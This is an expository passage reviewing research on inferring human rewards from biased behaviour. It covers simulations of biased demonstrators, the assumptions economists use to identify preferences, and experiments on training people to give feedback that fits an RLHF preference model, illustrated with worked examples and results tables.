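Shah and colleagues simulated people on grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. There were five kinds of bias: naïve hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence that the likeliest outcome will happen, and underconfidence about it. They added an unbiased person and gave each of the six a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve demonstrators. The score is how much true reward an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could earn. Averaging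 their results over the demonstrators gives these figures:

| The learner's planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be rational | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact rational planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either kind of rationality, mostly because each fixed assumption did badly on one group of demonstrators.

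The last row shows what the learner loses by using a network. With the unbiased, noiseless demonstrator, an exact rational planner scored 98.1 per cent, against 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 for Algorithm 2. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Without noise, the exact planner beat both algorithms on all five biases, even though it wrongly assumed that the person was rational.

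The ranking reversed when the demonstrators were noisy. The exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent with the noisy but otherwise unbiased demonstrator, while both algorithms scored about 91. So the conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise but not for all twelve. The comparison would have been fairer with an exact planner that also allowed for noise.

The score is also lenient. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well on these grids by finding the best square and staying there, so a wrong model of the bias lowers the score only slightly as long as the person eventually reaches that square. Chan and colleagues' log loss is stricter, which may be why wrong models did much more damage in their tests.

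Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without the initial training on a rational agent. Its average score fell from 86 per cent to 3. Yet its accuracy in predicting the unbiased demonstrator's moves on new grids, with the same rewards but different walls, rose from 64 per cent to 72. This can happen because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, a planner and a reward can be wrong in ways that cancel out in the behaviour. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right bias.

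Shah and colleagues attribute the limited benefit of learning the bias to the network's approximate planning, and expect better networks to make the approach practical. Neural networks have improved much since 2019, so the size of the loss may be out of date. The amount of data required is a more lasting obstacle. Shah and colleagues gave the learner 8,000 complete policies and, in Algorithm 1, the rewards behind 7,000 of them. Recordings of real people with known goals are much scarcer. Hong and colleagues, for example, recorded ten Lunar Lander players. People may also plan differently in an assigned game than in their own lives, where they have habits and shortcuts for familiar tasks.

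### What economists assume

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer what people want, how much they discount the future and what they believe about the consequences of their actions. In a decision problem with three states and two actions in each, a policy supplies only 3 independent numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor comprise 19. Rawat and Rust survey the assumptions economists use to close this gap.

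One assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate these beliefs from records of what happened. The assumption rules out optimism and the illusion of control from the start. Rawat and Rust point out that inverse reinforcement learning methods that never estimate the transitions make the same assumption implicitly.

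In the lunch problem, suppose the sandwich is worth 1, the warden turns back one walker in five, and a person with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 crosses 40 per cent of the time. If the person's beliefs are accurate, the meal must be worth 0.83 to them. But they would behave the same way if the meal were worth 2 and they believed they had only a 33 per cent chance of getting across. A learner that assumes rational expectations will mistake this pessimism for a dislike of the restaurant.

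A learner can also assume that it knows the rewards and infer the person's beliefs. If it knew that the meal was worth 2, it could calculate the 33 per cent. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let the researchers estimate how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attribute the servers' mistakes to distorted beliefs. Like Algorithm 1, this method infers the bias from a task with a known goal, but it needs far less data because it allows for only one kind of mistake.

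Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that, under rational expectations, some restrictions on the rewards are enough to identify it. For example, suppose the bridge is open and safe, and the learner knows that a voucher adds 1 to the reward for the restaurant meal. For a person with β = 1, the voucher raises the difference in value between the bridge and the kiosk by the discount factor. If the logarithm of the odds of crossing rises by 0.5, the discount factor is 0.5. The learner needs to know the value of the voucher, but not the value of either meal.

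When economists fix the reward of one action in every state, the situation sometimes suggests a natural choice. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on the story to 0, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of better episodes later. They can't tell from a good fit to the readers' choices whether 0 was the right value.

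Researchers can test such a model by changing the environment. Rawat and Rust describe work by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. A test like this can expose a wrong discount factor if the error affects the prediction. But it can't rule out that the person is perverse, because a perverse person responds to every change exactly as a rational one does. Ruling that out requires a normative assumption, though hardly anybody would dispute it in this case.

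Most of these methods still assume that people choose as well as they can, given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited ability to plan. In one exception from 2020, Hoiles and colleagues modeled comments on YouTube by assuming that attention carries a penalty, and they inferred the size of that penalty together with the reward.

### Asking people to fit the model

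A designer could ask the person to behave in a way that fits a chosen model, rather than look for a model that fits the person. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to give myopic (short-sighted) demonstrations, because these were more informative in their simulations. If the training worked, the designer would know the bias because they had asked for it. Chan and colleagues didn't test this and left it to future studies with real people.

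Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried something similar with people who compared behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a van crosses a grid. Most moves cost 1, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. They then saw pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and picked one from each pair. The researchers wanted these choices to follow one of two rules:

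- Partial return: prefer the path that collects more reward along the way.
- Regret: prefer the path that falls less far short of the best possible play.

Suppose one path takes the van three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. A second path takes it three squares closer without a coin, for a total of −3. Partial return favours the first path. But the first path leaves the van six squares further from the destination than the second, so it is 5 worse overall, and regret favours the second.

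Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people each path's partial return or regret, training them to calculate it, and changing the question. They compared each group with a control group that had no such help:

| Method | Intended rule | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
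| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | No clear effect | Yes |

Showing people the number works only as a demonstration, because calculating it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. The other methods can be used in practice. The most realistic one is to train people in one game and test them in another, because a designer who already knew the reward in the real task wouldn't need to infer it. People trained this way learned to follow partial return but not regret, which is harder to calculate. Those trained on regret also reported more trouble concentrating.

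In the case where the learned reward got worse, the training did make people follow the rule more closely, but partial return can leave an important part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't affect the comparison between two paths with the same number of moves, yet it can change whether the van should drive to the destination or keep moving forever. Only comparisons with a path that ends early can settle this, and just 72 of the 500 pairs included one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to this kind of ambiguity. Getting people to fit a model therefore helps only if behaviour that fits the model is informative about the reward.

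In the version closest to asking for myopia, one group said which path had "better immediate outcomes", while the control group said which path they preferred. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05), and the learner more often found a reward that led to nearly optimal driving. In another version of the game, with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of two reworded questions moved choices significantly towards the intended rule, and one moved them significantly towards the other rule.

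These groups were small, with nine or ten people each in the experiments on training and wording. The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the main test of the questions. The results come from people who understood the task well, so a designer who used the method more widely might get weaker effects.

The experiment shows that instructions can change how people apply a reward they have learned, but it doesn't test myopic demonstrations. Judging a finished path by its immediate results is easier than planning every move with a fixed horizon. A person asked to look only five steps ahead might sometimes look three or eight, and the learner would use the wrong horizon. A direct test would give people a known reward, ask some to plan only a few steps ahead and others to play as well as they can, and compare how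 accurately a learner inferred the reward from each group.
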